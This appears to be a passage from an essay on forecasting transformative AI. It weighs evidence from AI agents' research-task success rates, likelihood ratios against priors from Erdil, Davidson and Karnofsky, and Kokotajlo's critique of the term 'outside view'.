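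OpenAI has published figures on real work by its own research staff. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that its AI agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeed at 79 percent of the tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involve writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. Its researchers also said that the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people. (METR has separately estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but Infobae's *Anthropic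 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version.)

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam makes the strongest case against reading much into these trends, also using data from inside the companies. He argues that tests with clear right answers greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's measure implied, and the gap is widening. The data cover only four months at one company, and success rates on longer tasks did rise quickly. But real research is closer than a benchmark to what an intelligence explosion would require, so each of his data points deserves more weight than a benchmark result.

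None of these figures is a likelihood ratio, which requires an estimate of how probable such progress would be if no transition were near. Suppose the progress had a 90 percent chance of happening if AI will cause a transition within two doublings. Erdil puts the probability that AI would be the cause of a coming transition at only 65 percent, and if something else causes it, the progress is no more likely than it would be with no transition near. For the ratio to reach 6, the progress must have had only about a 10 percent chance of happening with no transition near. If that chance was 30 percent, the ratio is 2.3, and the probability of a transition rises from 14 to 27 percent.

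The 30 percent figure is easier to defend than the 10 percent figure. Computers beat the world chess champion and the internet spread around the world without any lasting jump in economic growth, so impressive technology can easily arrive when no transition is near.

Changes in skilled forecasters' estimates give a rough check. Superforecasters' probability of AGI by about 2050 rose from 20.5 percent in 2022 to about 40 percent in 2026, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6. The same factor would raise Erdil's 14 percent to about 30 percent. Even that may be too high, since evidence that AGI is near is weaker evidence that the economy will change with it. By this estimate, the evidence has moved a long way towards Erdil's standard but has not met it.

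The order of averaging and updating can matter too. Suppose the evidence is six times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. Averaging the four illustrative estimates arithmetically and then updating gives 71 percent, while updating each one and then averaging gives 55 percent. The lower figure leaves out the shift in trust that should also follow, towards the models that gave the evidence a higher probability. With geometric averaging, the result is 55 percent in either order.

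### The burden of proof

Many people think forecasts of transformative AI this century are so wild that they need extraordinary evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky tried to turn this reaction into explicit priors and see how low they are. By transformative AI he mainly means systems that can automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave it more than a 10 percent chance by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060, and about two-thirds by 2100.

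The lowest prior comes from counting centuries. If humanity has between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, the chance that any given century is the most important is tiny. Karnofsky replies that this century is already unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at the present rate for more than about another 80 centuries. Before considering AI, he thinks a chance of about 1 in 1,000 per century is reasonable, though he admits this is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate.

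Karnofsky then turns to priors closer to the question, such as Davidson's central estimates for AGI, which include 13 percent by 2060. He considers these not much lower than his own, so he sees no enormous burden of proof. He adds that long-run growth has mostly accelerated and that the history of excessive AI predictions is less damning than people think. He also distrusts any rule that would lead people living in the most important century to conclude that they weren't.

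The best reply is that even an ordinary burden of proof can require strong evidence. Moving from 20 percent to two-thirds requires a likelihood ratio of 8, and moving from 13 percent to even odds requires nearly 7. Erdil thought the evidence couldn't supply a ratio of about that size. He was answering another of Karnofsky's posts, which reported Cotra's forecast. He agreed that the world looks much as it would two to five doublings before a transition, but objected that the prior still makes a transition that soon unlikely. Moving from Davidson's low estimate of 5 percent by 2100 to two-thirds would require a ratio of 38.

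Davidson's priors are also for AGI, as Karnofsky notes, and much of what sounds wild would come after it. Karnofsky gives at least a 50 percent chance that humans will stop being the main force in world events soon after transformative AI arrives. Combined with his forecast for transformative AI, that implies at least a one-third chance of something close to Vinge's singularity by 2100. To reach one-third from the 15 percent for an AI-driven growth transition, a forecaster needs evidence about 3 times likelier if such a singularity is coming than if it isn't. Starting from the economists' 1 percent, she needs evidence about 50 times likelier. Karnofsky has shown that his view doesn't require evidence a million times likelier if it is true, but it still requires strong evidence about the later steps.

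### One name for many methods

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the term "outside view" itself. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he lists things he has heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting anything that sounds like science fiction. Cotra's model appears on both this list and his list of things people call inside views.

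Kokotajlo guesses that "outside view," which originally meant using a reference class, is used that way only about 20 percent of the time. He worries that applying the term to other methods gives them credibility they haven't earned. Someone who says that AGI is unlikely "on the outside view" may be relying on a dataset or may only find the idea strange. Kokotajlo recommends naming the method instead, and calling a comparison an analogy when the cases are few or not very similar.

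His advice changes how several of the estimates above look. Roodman extended a trend. A reader who adopts the survey, tournament or panel figures is deferring to other people. Erdil's two completed eras are closer to an analogy than to a reference class. Davidson comes nearest to the original meaning, although he chose his first-trial probability largely by judgement.

The name "outside view" can still be useful for methods that don't require a theory of how people will build AGI. But Kahneman's evidence for the outside view came from projects with many close precedents, and none of these estimates can draw on precedents like that.
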